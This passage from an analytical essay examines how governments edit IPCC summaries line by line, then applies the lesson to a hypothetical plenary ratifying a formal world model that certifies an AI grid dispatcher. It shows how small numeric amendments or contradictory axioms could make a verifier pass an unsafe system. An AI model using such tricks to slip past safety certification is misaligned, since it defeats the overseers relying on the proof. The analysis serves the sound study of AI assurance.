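The plenary made a third of the revisions but accounted for 46 per cent of the added length. Delegates asked for examples and for the practical implications of findings, and the authors could often provide them. Delegates approved three long tables fairly quickly, perhaps because the authors could easily fit more examples into them.

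These figures suggest that the session was useful and mostly harmless, but the people who did the counting had helped to produce the text. Christopher Field, one of the study's four authors, had co-chaired Working Group II, and he, Mach and Michael Mastrandrea were among the editors of its report. They chose this SPM because they knew it best. That helped them explain the changes, since an outsider would often have to guess why a sentence had changed. It also meant that people who had run the process were judging whether its changes had improved the text. Patrick Freeman, who checked Mach's coding, was not one of the editors, which reduces this problem a little.

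The list of purposes is probably a bigger problem. It has no category for wording that became vaguer, or for text that delegates removed because they could not agree on it. The nearest category, which Mach and colleagues used four times, covers changes that followed from the session's rules and conventions. If a delegate had persuaded the authors to replace a number with "some", the change would presumably have gone under emphasis, balance or qualification. So the study shows well why people asked for changes, but it can't measure dilution.

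Counting also gives a reworded caption the same weight as a reversed conclusion. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Gabriel Chan, who worked on the 2014 report on cutting emissions, said the study matched his experience of the process but had not examined how well the final summaries represent the full reports. Testing that would mean starting from the findings in the chapters and checking whether the SPM states, softens or omits each one.

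### What the 2014 summary on emissions lost

The SPM that Mach and colleagues classified was not typical of the difficult cases either. They measured cutting by dividing the number of words an SPM lost by the number it gained. The ratio was between 0.07 and 0.17 for six of the eight summaries, including the one they classified, but 0.47 for Working Group II's 2007 summary and 0.33 for Working Group III's summary on cutting emissions, which governments approved in Berlin in April 2014.

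The Berlin summary still grew by 27 per cent overall, but its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, and the summary lost three figures and ten figure panels that showed emissions with countries grouped by region or income. Both of the heavily cut summaries came out of unusually bitter sessions. The bitterness may have caused the cuts, but Mach and colleagues suggest that rewriting could also have caused the bitterness. Authors may have changed these two drafts so much before the sessions that delegates had too little time to study the new text.

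The figures mattered in 2014 because governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement a year later. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set emission targets only for the countries listed in an annex to the UNFCCC, roughly the industrialised countries of the time, and a central question was whether that division would continue. A chart sorting countries by income would have suggested a new division, with the IPCC's authority behind it.

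The charts were also awkward for both sides. Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*, explains that industrialised countries had contributed most to emissions since the industrial revolution, which supports the argument that they should do most now. But their emissions had levelled off in the latest decade, while those of upper-middle-income countries, including China, had risen fast.

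The quarrel was foreseeable from governments' written comments. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes 2024) collects some of these, mostly without naming the country. One government objected to a statement that developed countries bore much of the responsibility, arguing that developing countries had produced 48 per cent of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. Another wanted to delete a phrase saying that emissions from countries without Kyoto targets had grown rapidly. China complained that the draft focused too much on the years from 2000 to 2010 and left out cumulative emissions per person.

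A box in Working Group III's 2007 report, showing how developed and developing countries might share emission cuts, shaped discussion at that year's climate conference in Bali, although governments eventually rejected its approach. In 2014, countries that opposed the income groups told the session they feared policymakers would use the SPM in the same way. A contact group discussed the matter for three days without agreeing, and delegates then deleted the figures and accompanying paragraphs. Hughes, following the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, counts four figures rather than three.

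On the last night, scientists and delegates worked until morning on the section about international cooperation, failed to find a compromise, and removed most of the text. Stavins, whose chapter the section summarised, protested in a letter to the IPCC's Bureau, then published the letter and the deleted text on his blog.

### Whether the losses discredit approval

Stavins complained that governments treated any text in the SPM that conflicted with their negotiating positions as unacceptable, but he did not claim that they had altered the conclusions of the full report. David Victor, an international relations expert at the University of California, objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed were robust after years of work and review. He too stressed that the chapters still contained the material. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the Working Group, replied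 that the SPM remained scientifically credible and that the authors had kept it consistent with the report.

Edenhofer's reply doesn't really answer Victor, because the authors in Berlin could refuse a false sentence but had no comparable way to insist that a true one be included.

Navroz Dubash, writing with two other lead authors on the same report, defended approval itself, calling it "precisely what makes the IPCC distinct" from other technical reports. They argued that authors should work out in advance how governments will read a chart and find a way of presenting the data that governments can accept, rather than try to insulate the SPM from politics. This is sensible, but it works only if such a presentation exists. If one government objects to the categories themselves, a better design won't help much.

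Field defended approval more warmly, describing it to Inside Climate News as "a little jewel", the only place where scientists can test their explanations on governments and governments can help to shape the message. He and Stavins were describing sessions held within a fortnight of each other under the same rules. Field's session dealt with the impacts of climate change, and Stavins's with who should cut emissions, which governments were negotiating at the time. Stavins later said that asking people to approve text on matters they were still negotiating "may just have been an impossible task". By then he, Chan and other colleagues had recommended giving delegates and scientists more time together before the session.

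The most useful lesson of the dispute for world models seems to be that governments approved a great deal of uncomfortable climate science, including the findings on observed warming, and fought hardest over categories that might determine each country's obligations. A limit on blackouts would probably cause a similar dispute if it determined which country paid for new power lines, even if the engineering was sound.

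### The 2022 summary and its qualifiers

Working Group III's next summary, approved in 2022, also grew a great deal. O'Reilly and colleagues report that delegates settled disagreements by adding text, especially footnotes, and that the SPM became a third longer. Hughes puts the growth at two-thirds, from 31 pages to 53, and calls the result the longest SPM ever. Page counts depend on layout and figure size, so the two estimates may describe the same changes.

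Much of the new text qualified the existing text. One participant told O'Reilly and colleagues that some governments "got us to add so many qualifiers" and picked on every line. The word "unabated" is a good example, describing the use of fossil fuels without equipment to capture the carbon dioxide. According to Hughes, the Bulletin recorded seven attempts by Saudi Arabia to insert it into sentences on reducing emissions. The word changes a sentence about giving up fossil fuels into one about giving up their use without carbon capture. The new sentence may still be true, and engineers may even find it more exact, but it allows a conclusion that the original excluded.

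Hughes suspects that some governments lengthened the summary to stop its findings from spreading, since short messages spread more easily. That is possible, but length alone is weak evidence of intent, because compromise among governments would also produce a long text. O'Reilly and colleagues write that statements in the SPM can cancel each other out because every government wants something in it, and that readers have been able to quote the IPCC in support of both urgent change and continued fossil fuel extraction.

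Qualifiers don't always weaken a text, however. Another author told O'Reilly and colleagues that the approved wording was closer to the "more nuanced but less punchy" text the author had first written. In that case the drafting team had sharpened a finding, and the plenary restored the caution. Comparing the draft with the final SPM can therefore give the wrong answer, because whether a qualifier is a loss depends on whether the underlying report contains it.

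The choice of draft also matters in comparisons by journalists. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* mentions a comparison between a summary that scientists leaked in 2021 and the published version. The authors, the governments or both could have made any changes between two such texts. The article also treats the sentence that Denmark proposed at Interlaken as if it had been in the draft.

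Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, argue that ties between governments and report authors of the same nationality can bias a report, and they test this on government comments on drafts of the 2022 summary. The question matters because authorship is concentrated. Hughes finds that 14 countries supplied 60 per cent of the authors who drafted SPMs in the last two assessments, and that the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34 per cent.

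### What authors leave out beforehand

All of these comparisons start from a draft that authors wrote with the session in mind. Mach and colleagues, for instance, started from the version that governments received for comment, so their count leaves out anything authors had already dropped. Their 598 author revisions also include changes that governments had requested in writing, so the 288 revisions made in the plenary understate governments' influence.

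It is hard to judge whether this caution is necessary. Working Group III dropped its 2022 feasibility figure before its approval session, but Working Group II kept a similar figure on climate adaptation. Many governments found that figure too complex, and some disliked its lack of regional detail, but they approved it a few weeks before the Working Group III session. On the other hand, Working Group III defended its investment figure despite hostile comments, and lost it. Two or three figures can't show whether authors are generally too timid, but they do suggest that authors predict governments' reactions rather badly.

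Some subjects may never reach the drafting stage. O'Reilly and colleagues note that the chapters describe political obstacles to climate action, but that this material never came close to appearing in the 2022 summary.

In Science|Business' *Playing semantics risks undermining climate action*, IPCC vice-chair Diana Ürge-Vorsatz describes signs of similar caution at the start of the next assessment. In one outline, the experts' long heading about moving from unabated fossil fuels to electrification and clean energy became "Energy transitions". A reference to the legal aspects of responding to losses and damages became "other approaches", and "accelerating" climate action became "enabling" it. Ürge-Vorsatz would not call this lobbying by countries and attributed it to changed national priorities and wider shifts in society. But she has also seen scientists avoid terms that caused disputes in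 earlier plenaries, and some researchers appear to be changing the language of their own papers in the hope that the IPCC will cite them.

This is one insider's impression, and it concerns outlines, not SPMs. If she is right, though, the loss would be worse than any deletion in an approval session, because the chapters would eventually lack the finding too and comparing the texts would not reveal it. In the dispatcher example, A's engineers might leave storms out of the first draft of the world model because they expected a tiresome argument with B about winter maintenance.

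### Two failures in the chapters

Governments approve the words of the SPM, but two of the IPCC's most damaging controversies were about the chapters behind it.

In November 1995 Working Group I met in Madrid to approve the SPM of its second report. The Saudi delegation objected repeatedly. According to Hughes, it had missed the smaller meeting where delegates and authors worked out the disputed wording. Ben Santer, the lead author of Chapter 8, on whether humans were causing the observed warming, lost his temper. The head of the Saudi delegation told him that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. The approved SPM stated that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate.

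Santer then revised Chapter 8 in response to review comments and the discussion in Madrid, and removed its closing summary. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. He pointed out that the published chapter lacked several passages from the version the Working Group had accepted, including some that expressed doubt about a human cause. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, made similar accusations. Santer and the IPCC's leaders answered that reviewers had asked for the changes, that the procedures allowed them, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

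The defence was scientifically sound, and later research has strongly confirmed the conclusion that Seitz attacked. But an outsider who saw only the two versions of the chapter could not easily tell whether a change was a correction or a manoeuvre. Authors must list in writing whatever they change to match the SPM, which lets readers check the changes. For the 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC's *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment* (2022) lists each edit with the SPM section that prompted it and the chapter, page and line it affects. IPCC staff call these edits "tricklebacks". A rival state would need at least this much detail, since it would have less reason than a climate scientist to assume good faith.

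The second controversy was about a plain mistake in Working Group II's 2007 report. The chapter on Asia said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the earth kept warming at the current rate. No peer-reviewed research supported the date, which came from a report by the conservation group WWF that had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the date stayed in. In January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret and admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

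Governments had accepted that chapter rather than approved it, which meant they had agreed not to examine it. The date, which was wrong by centuries, did not appear in the SPM. The SPM came out of one of the hardest-fought sessions in the IPCC's history, in which delegates argued through the night over how certain it should sound. It had the highest ratio of cuts to additions of the eight SPMs that Mach and colleagues studied. Press reports described a lead author walking out after China and Saudi Arabia secured a lower level of certainty for one statement, though accounts differ.

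Line-by-line approval might not have caught the mistake anyway. A sentence giving 2035 would have agreed with the underlying report and so passed the plenary's test. Only a delegate who knew about glaciers and was willing to question the chapter itself could have stopped it. Similarly, if A's engineers put a wrong failure rate in a world model's table of several thousand numbers, delegates could compare the summary with the table and find nothing wrong. B's engineers discovered the problem with the storms because they had their own records.

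### Five kinds of change

Neither the IPCC nor Mach and colleagues sort changes by whether they remove information. Roughly, a sentence gives information if some possible state of the world would make it false, and it gives more information the more such states it rules out. The table applies this definition to IPCC examples and to an invented sentence from a summary of the dispatcher's world model: "Winter storms bring down both lines about once in 1,000 years."

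| Change | IPCC example | The same change to the storm sentence | Effect on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarified | Most common purpose of the authors' revisions to Working Group II's 2014 summary | "In any year, the chance that a winter storm brings down both lines is about 1 in 1,000." | None lost, and more readers can use it |
| Expanded | Findings on global economic impacts, from 113 words to 259 | Adds: "Ice on the cables is the usual cause." | Some gained, though the main point may be harder to find |
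| Qualified | Footnote on limited evidence in the 2022 passage on exceeding 1.5°C | Adds: "This estimate rests on 40 years of records." | Gained if the underlying report contains the limit, otherwise lost |
| Made vague | Sentence on the cost of emission-intensive systems, 2023 | "Storms may, in some conditions, affect both lines." | Lost |
| Deleted | Emissions by country group, 2014 | No sentence | Lost from the summary |

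Qualified and vague sentences are hard to tell apart because both sound more cautious than the original. A good qualification states a limit that readers can check. The qualified sentence in the table would be false if the records turned out to cover only ten years. It is hard to imagine any discovery that would make the vague one false, and an engineer could not calculate anything from it. Several of the qualifiers in the 2022 summary are useful. Others are vague, such as the 2023 sentence on costs, which refers to "some regions and sectors" without naming them.

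Going by the figures from Working Group II's 2014 summary, most changes fall into the first three rows. This is fair evidence that an ordinary session does little harm, but weaker evidence about a bad one, where a single deletion can matter more than a hundred clarifications. Expansion can also do harm without removing anything, because a minister who reads only the first two pages of a 53-page summary may miss the finding that matters.

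Vagueness and deletion do limited damage in the IPCC because the chapters keep what the SPM loses. The charts of emissions by income group deleted from the 2014 SPM stayed in the longer Technical Summary, and the authors republished them in the journal *Science* less than three months after the approval session.

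## What approval secures from governments

Scientists could avoid all of these losses by publishing their own summary, as those whose charts were deleted did. The usual reason for putting up with approval is that it commits the governments that take part. Rajendra Pachauri, who then chaired the IPCC, told a UN summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved its latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". De Pryck and Hulme describe a general expectation that once governments have approved a statement, they cannot question it in other international meetings, above all in the UNFCCC negotiations. *Klimawandel* (2026), a German news agency report in the Rhein-Zeitung, still states as fact that all governments recognise the findings after adoption.

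The argument could mean that a government finds it harder to deny a sentence after approving it, or that it feels obliged to act as though the sentence were true. Approval seems to make denial awkward, but there is much less sign that it makes governments feel obliged to act.

### Why governments expect to be quoted

Governments fight hard over the sentences they approve, which suggests that they expect those sentences to be cited later. In 2018 the IPCC approved the SPM of a special report on warming of 1.5°C. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018) describes a dispute over two paragraphs on international cooperation. Developing countries wanted to mention the "principle of equity and fairness", and pointed to those words in the underlying report. The United States refused, because parties to the climate talks might then say that science supported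 the principle. It was willing to debate such principles "in their proper place". After more than seven hours, delegates settled on "taking into account equity as well as effectiveness".

In 2022, the United States similarly wanted to replace "losses and damages" with "impacts" in Working Group II's summary. Bomzan (2022), in *IPCC: Controversy over "losses and damages"*, reports that the main US concern was the Paris Agreement talks, where developing countries were seeking money for loss and damage. The phrase stayed in the summary in a weaker form. One sentence now refers to the "adverse impacts" of tropical cyclones "with related losses and damages", and a footnote defines the term.

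Both accounts come from Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, so they may be too critical of the United States. But the countries that opposed income groups in 2014 gave the same reason for objecting. Governments would be unlikely to spend seven hours on one phrase if they thought approval meant nothing.

Approved findings reach the negotiations. According to a Reuters report, *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), IPCC assessments have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades. The negotiations also shape what the IPCC assesses. Hughes describes how, in 1998, the UNFCCC's scientific advisory body requested a special report on carbon storage in land and forests. Governments had already written controversial rules on the subject into the Kyoto Protocol for political and economic reasons, and the report gave those rules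 a scientific basis and governments a method for applying them.

Campaign groups have also used the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits because of their political status, according to De Pryck and Hulme, and Reuters reports that international court rulings have cited IPCC reports. This is weaker evidence for the ownership argument, since a judge may cite a finding simply because the science is good.

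Within the IPCC, prior approval is a strong argument for keeping wording in later reports, but governments can still contest it. *Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval* (Bose and Bomzan, 2023) reports that governments at Interlaken argued at length over including past emissions among the things that have held back climate-resilient development, a point they had approved a year earlier. The United States led the resistance. Developed countries also resisted repeating an approved reference to their pledge of 100 billion dollars a year in climate finance. Both points were eventually included.

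### Approval without endorsement

After approving the 1.5°C summary, the United States asked the IPCC to state in the meeting report that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of everything in the summary. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the report. All four were members of the Panel that had approved it, and the UNFCCC had invited the IPCC to write it. According to De Pryck and Hulme, the four feared that others would use the report to call for more stringent action.

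This episode is compatible with the modest version of the ownership argument, because refusing to welcome a report does not contradict any sentence in it. The American statement is harder to reconcile with that argument. In it, the government did not identify any finding it rejected, which left it free to dispute any of them later.

Saudi Arabia is a more direct counterexample. In 2007 it joined China in trying to weaken the statement that greenhouse gases from human activity had very likely caused most of the observed warming, but the statement passed with "very likely" intact. At the Copenhagen climate conference two years later, as Hughes recounts, the Saudi chief negotiator, Mohammad Al Sabban, suggested that leaked emails between climate scientists cast doubt on whether humans were causing global warming. Al Sabban had led Saudi delegations to IPCC approval sessions. A leaked American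 diplomatic cable indicates that his government later lost confidence in him, but because he misjudged the negotiations, not because he disputed the science.

Nobody appears to have tested the ownership argument systematically, for instance by checking whether governments dispute approved sentences less often than findings that stayed in the chapters. Judging by these cases, approval makes findings a little harder to deny, but a government with enough at stake can still deny them. If country B approved the dispatcher's world model and then declared that approval was not endorsement, A's certificate would be worth hardly more to B than it was before the approval.

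### Who takes part

A government can hardly regard a text as its own if it had no part in settling it. Hughes finds that an average of 111 governments have attended the approval of the synthesis report that concludes an assessment, and that only 42 attended all five of the sessions she studied. Of the 177 countries that came at least once, 104 typically sent a single delegate, who cannot sit in two contact groups at once. The small meetings are in English outside the interpreters' working hours.

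Far fewer governments speak often. O'Reilly and colleagues put the active group at about forty, and Hughes at about thirty. Hughes based her figure on how often the Earth Negotiations Bulletin named each government in its reports on the three Working Group sessions of the Sixth Assessment. The European Union and its members made 24 per cent of the recorded interventions, India 15 per cent, Saudi Arabia 11 per cent and the United States 9 per cent. These figures measure how often governments spoke, not their influence, and they leave out the contact groups, where the Bulletin does not name countries. Japan sends the largest delegation, averaging 15 people, but spoke much less than India, whose delegation to synthesis sessions has averaged fewer than three.

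The imbalance starts well before the session. The few countries that supply most of the SPM authors also tend to send the most comments. Nine of the ten governments that commented most on the first draft of Working Group I's 2007 summary represented countries that together had supplied 78 per cent of its authors.

Many poorer states send no comments. In a 2009 IPCC survey, 6 of the 19 developing and transition countries that replied (31.6 per cent) had not reviewed any part of the third or fourth assessments, against 12.5 per cent of developed countries. Hughes thinks the true share for developing and transition countries is probably higher. Delegates from states that sent no comments arrive without a prepared position on the technical passages and can offer only general remarks.

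Small states can partly make up for this. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6 per cent of the interventions in the Sixth Assessment, twice China's share. Saint Kitts and Nevis sent four delegates to Interlaken, three of whom worked for Climate Analytics, a research institute. A small neighbour of A and B could similarly borrow engineers to examine a world model, although it would have to trust whoever lent them.

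### Contesting a text that others wrote

For a government with few authors and no review team, the plenary is often the first real chance to change the report. Hughes argues that Caribbean states and others in their position have to influence the report there because they could not do so in the chapters. India's representative, Thiagarajan Jayaraman, told Reuters that the reports sometimes "simply ducked" questions of equity. He objects that the models behind the IPCC's emission scenarios take too little account of rich countries' past emissions and poorer countries' need to develop.

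India, Saudi Arabia and China had some success with this objection at Interlaken. The draft summary mentioned only in a footnote that the scenarios did not factor in equity. Germany and other developed countries resisted giving the point more prominence, but after long exchanges it moved into the box that explains the scenarios. The box now states that most of them "do not make explicit assumptions about global equity". The models did not change, but readers no longer had to find the assumption in a footnote. B's engineers would be making a similar request if they asked A to state openly that its model treats line failures as independent.

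According to Bose and Raman, delegates from developing countries also found a weakness in the draft 1.5°C summary. The draft predicted that about 13 per cent of the world's land would change from one ecosystem type to another at 2°C of warming, and about half as much at 1.5°C. The delegates pointed out that the figures came from a single study, which had compared 1°C with 2°C, and that the authors had interpolated the value for 1.5°C. Developed countries replied that one had to trust the experts. The approved paragraph gives 4 per cent at 1°C and 13 per cent at 2°C, followed by the estimate for 1.5°C. It does not mention interpolation, but a careful reader can now work out where the estimate came from.

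Other attempts to change the text failed. In 2023 India wanted a sentence about the emissions of the richest and poorest households to include where those households were. Kenya, Mexico, Niger, Bolivia and several others supported the addition, but the United States opposed it, and delegates approved the sentence without it.

Some of these interventions were political, but people who do not share an assumption are often the first to notice it. A panel of like-minded modellers might have left both the equity footnote and the interpolation unchanged. Exposing such assumptions seems to be an advantage of approval, separate from any commitment it secures. But approval takes time, which is hardest for governments with small delegations to spare.

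### The last night

Approval sessions always overrun, according to the IPCC's secretary, Abdalah Mokssit. Working Group III's online session in 2022 finished more than 40 hours late. The session in Interlaken, Switzerland, finished 49 hours late, and delegates had to stay in the town to see it through.

Delegations from 135 countries had registered for Interlaken. By Saturday night many had left, especially those from developing countries, because they could not change their travel plans. The IPCC's secretariat offered to arrange longer stays, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that almost no developing country could accept. On Sunday the Brazilian delegate, the last from South America, announced that he also had to leave. The African delegates had already gone. Bose and Bomzan list China, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Cuba as the developing countries present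 at the formal adoption. The Bulletin also records Mexico speaking in the final hours.

The remaining delegates agreed informally not to change the text unless they had to, out of fairness to those who had left. This did not solve the problem, because the IPCC takes silence as consent, even from delegates who are absent. An African government that later wanted to dispute a sentence approved on Sunday could fairly say it had never agreed to it.

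Some participants suspect that governments prolong the sessions on purpose, and Hughes describes several ways to do this. A delegation can speak on every line, reopen passages that the plenary has approved, or skip a small meeting and then reject its result because it was absent. A one-person delegation may miss the same meeting only because another clashed with it, so outsiders cannot easily tell a tactic from a shortage of staff. Governments that use these methods too often lose goodwill, which limits them somewhat.

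Experienced chairs also let delegates talk freely early in the week to earn their trust, then rely on the approaching deadline to hurry them. This can go wrong, as it did in 2007, when Working Group II's chairs left difficult passages until late in the session. The session ran into an extra day, and some participants called it one of the worst meetings they had ever attended.

At Interlaken, developed countries accused developing countries of causing delays. Bose and Bomzan reply that developed countries did the same whenever the text turned to finance. One veteran told the Bulletin that the session might have been slow because it was rigorous. Whatever the cause, a long overrun favours governments that can afford several delegates and flexible tickets. Brazil and Mexico suggested scheduling longer sessions or paying for a second delegate from each developing country. Both would cost little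 compared with the years of work on the reports.

### Deadlock over the seventh assessment

Most earlier disputes were about wording, but since 2024 governments have been unable to agree even on when the next three reports should appear. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told Reuters that the Panel normally settles this "in a matter of minutes". The Panel has now failed to do so at six sessions in a row.

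The reports' completion date matters because the Paris Agreement requires governments to review their collective progress every five years, and the second review ends at the UN climate conference in late 2028. The co-chairs proposed finishing all three reports by September 2028, and the High Ambition Coalition, a group of more than 30 countries, wants them ready for the review. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran and several others want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to appear in 2029.

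Supporters of a later date argue that scientists in poorer countries need more time to publish their research and to do unpaid IPCC work alongside their jobs. Kenya's representative, Joyce Kimutai, said that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) adds that IPCC authors started only after they were selected in August 2025, so the early timetable would give them less than three years. But Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, told Reuters that some countries were using the debate as a "stalling tactic". Russia's economy ministry said that blaming oil producers was a "deliberate misrepresentation".

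The poorest countries mostly seem to want the reports sooner, though others often argue for delay on their behalf. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* reports that the Least Developed Countries group expressed concern in October 2026 about proposals for longer timelines. Zambia thought the 2028 date was feasible with safeguards, such as review periods that do not overlap. This weakens the argument that delay would make the process more inclusive but does not refute it, because Kenya has the same difficulties and draws the opposite conclusion.

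Delegates at the October session in Addis Ababa narrowed seven timetables to four, with the last report due between September 2028 and July 2029. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, then suspended the meeting with no timetable or budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that he called it a "profound disappointment". Delegates resumed online on 1 December and agreed on a 2027 budget early on 4 December, but put off the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March.

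According to a French diplomatic source quoted in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*, opponents of the 2028 date first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work, and gave up when China joined the majority. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Vautard called the IPCC's cheerful press release "misleading" because the work can continue only under very difficult conditions.

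Skea had warned that the reports could be ready for the 2028 review only if governments agreed on a timetable by the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date have largely got it without anyone agreeing to it, because consensus rules favour those who are content with no decision. A contributor with three decades of IPCC experience makes the point more angrily in bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), accusing several governments of "weaponizing UN consensus rules as a procedural brake".

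Earlier approval has not protected the IPCC's terms from later challenge either. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reports that vice-chair Diana Ürge-Vorsatz complained about the February 2025 session in Hangzhou, China. She said that terms including "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" had been questioned, replaced or deleted in the working documents, and on this occasion she blamed certain delegates. Governments had approved summaries containing both terms two years earlier.

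### When a major power leaves

The United States, the IPCC's biggest funder, sent no delegates to Hangzhou. On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations that his administration called "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", and Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* lists the IPCC among them. For UN bodies, the president's memorandum defines withdrawal as ceasing to take part in or fund them. Less than three years earlier, the previous administration's delegate at Interlaken had told the plenary that he trusted the IPCC as the best source of information on the climate crisis, but his approval did not bind the next administration.

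The withdrawal does not alter the science, and the United States remains on record as having approved six assessments. But having called the whole organisation harmful, the United States loses little by disowning a sentence in one of its reports. Future summaries will have the consensus of only the remaining governments, so negotiators will not be able to remind the United States that it agreed to them.

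The content of the summaries may change too. Without American objections, other governments might approve stronger language on equity or losses and damages, which would make it harder for a later American government to accept the text. They might also become less willing to approve sentences that go against their own interests if a major competitor has not accepted the same text. Both effects are guesses, since the Panel has not yet approved a summary in the seventh cycle.

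A state that would lose little by leaving also has some power while it stays. Other states may weaken a text to persuade it to stay, and it can still leave afterwards.

The IPCC can lose a major power and remain useful, because any government can still read its reports. A ratified world model would be more fragile, because its purpose is to let particular rivals rely on each other's proofs. If B left the plenary, the remaining governments could still agree on how often winter storms bring down both lines, but the agreement would not include the country that A's certificate was meant to reassure.

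## How clause-by-clause amendment can spoil a formal model

Suppose countries A and B both stay in the plenary and go through the dispatcher's world model clause by clause, as governments do with a Summary for Policymakers (SPM). They amend some clauses, delete those they cannot agree on, and approve the rest. Nobody appears to have tried this with a formal model, so any account of what could go wrong has to rely on invented cases and some established results in logic and hardware engineering.

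An SPM can absorb much of this editing because its sentences depend on each other only loosely. If delegates weaken one sentence, the others keep their meaning, and a reader's overall impression shifts a little. A verifier, however, combines every clause of the model and the specification in a single deduction that ends in a pass or a fail, so an edit that looks harmless in its own clause can still decide the result.

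### Small cuts that multiply

In an invented example, A's engineers model what happens when a heatwave leaves a river too warm to cool a large power station. A big blackout follows only if the station shuts, the reserve station fails to start, and the operators cut demand too late. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the yearly probability of the blackout is the product of all three. The specification caps that yearly probability at 0.0001.

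| Step | Authors' estimate | Authors' range | After amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat shuts the power station in a given year | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.03 |
| The reserve station fails to start | 0.05 | 0.0375 to 0.0625 | 0.0375 |
| The operators cut demand too late | 0.10 | 0.075 to 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Large blackout in a given year | 0.0002 | | about 0.000084 |

Under the draft model, the dispatcher fails by a factor of two. Three delegations then each ask to cut one number by a quarter, and with those cuts the dispatcher passes.

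At the IPCC, the authors judge whether an amendment agrees with the underlying report. All three of these amendments do, because each new number lies within the range the authors stated. Each also seems minor. The first cut lowers the product to 0.00015 and the second to about 0.00011. Both values are still above the ceiling, so the first two delegations can truthfully say their amendments did not change the result. The third delegation is asking only for what the others have already received.

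The three estimates are much harder to defend together than separately. If every value within each range is equally likely and the errors in the estimates are independent, the chance that the true product lies below the ceiling is about 0.3 per cent. By approving three reasonable numbers, the authors would also have approved a conclusion they had good reason to think false.

In a longer chain, smaller cuts to each factor have the same effect. Lowering each of ten factors by 7 per cent roughly halves the product, and few engineers would claim to know an operator's error rate that precisely. Engineers call calculations of this kind fault trees. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a fault tree can be read as a deduction in probabilistic logic, which makes every number in it a premise of the proof.

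A government that wanted to keep A's dispatcher off the grid could use the same method to push the estimate up. Raising each factor by a quarter gives about 0.0004. Opposing amendments might partly cancel out, but if most governments taking part had AI systems of their own awaiting certification, they would mostly have an interest in lower numbers.

### Two axioms that cannot both be true

When two governments disagree at the IPCC, the authors can often give each of them a sentence. At Interlaken, they met China's request about the growth of emissions by printing the rates for both decades. A summary of the dispatcher's world model might contain an equivalent compromise that most readers would call balanced: "The two cross-border lines usually fail for unrelated reasons. Winter storms have brought down both lines at once."

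Now suppose the plenary writes both positions into the model as axioms. A's says that the lines fail independently, which in A's model puts the yearly probability of a joint failure at 1 in a million. B's says that this probability is at least 1 in 2,000. The two axioms contradict each other, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

The proof takes two steps. Let R be A's claim about the joint failure, and let S be any statement, such as "this dispatcher never causes a blackout". R is true by A's axiom, so "R or S" is true. But R is false by B's axiom, so S must be true. A verifier that worked from both axioms could therefore certify any dispatcher as safe, however dangerous. Separate checkers in each country would not help, because every step is valid and they would all accept the proof. Logicians have designed systems that block the second step, but the proof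 assistants in common use allow it.

Delegates would probably notice this clash, since the two axioms are about the same event, but other clashes can stay hidden for decades. In the early 1970s a manuscript began to circulate in which the logician Kurt Gödel derived the existence of God from a short list of axioms. Philosophers discussed it widely, but nobody noticed that the axioms were inconsistent until 2013, when an automated theorem prover called Leo-II found the contradiction (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*).

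Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property from which all its other properties follow, but he left out the requirement that the thing have that property. According to Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel-Paleo, the logician Dana Scott added this requirement to his version for cosmetic reasons. Without it, a property that nothing has becomes an essence of everything, which leads to the contradiction. A delegate who wanted a shorter text could easily propose cutting a condition that looked as redundant as this one.

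How the plenary combines two positions also matters. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state of the world and each action. If delegates treat A's and B's statements as joint requirements, no distribution satisfies both, so the set is empty. The blackout ceiling then holds only because there are no distributions to check, which gives no assurance about the dispatcher. If they treat the statements as alternatives, the set contains both A's and B's distributions, and the dispatcher has to meet the ceiling under each. Delegates can approve the two statements as neighbouring sentences in a summary without choosing between these readings.

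A world model written as a simulation program is less prone to this problem, because it can run with only one failure rate at a time. But then the plenary cannot give each side its own clause, and whoever edits the number last sets the failure rate.

### What a deletion removes

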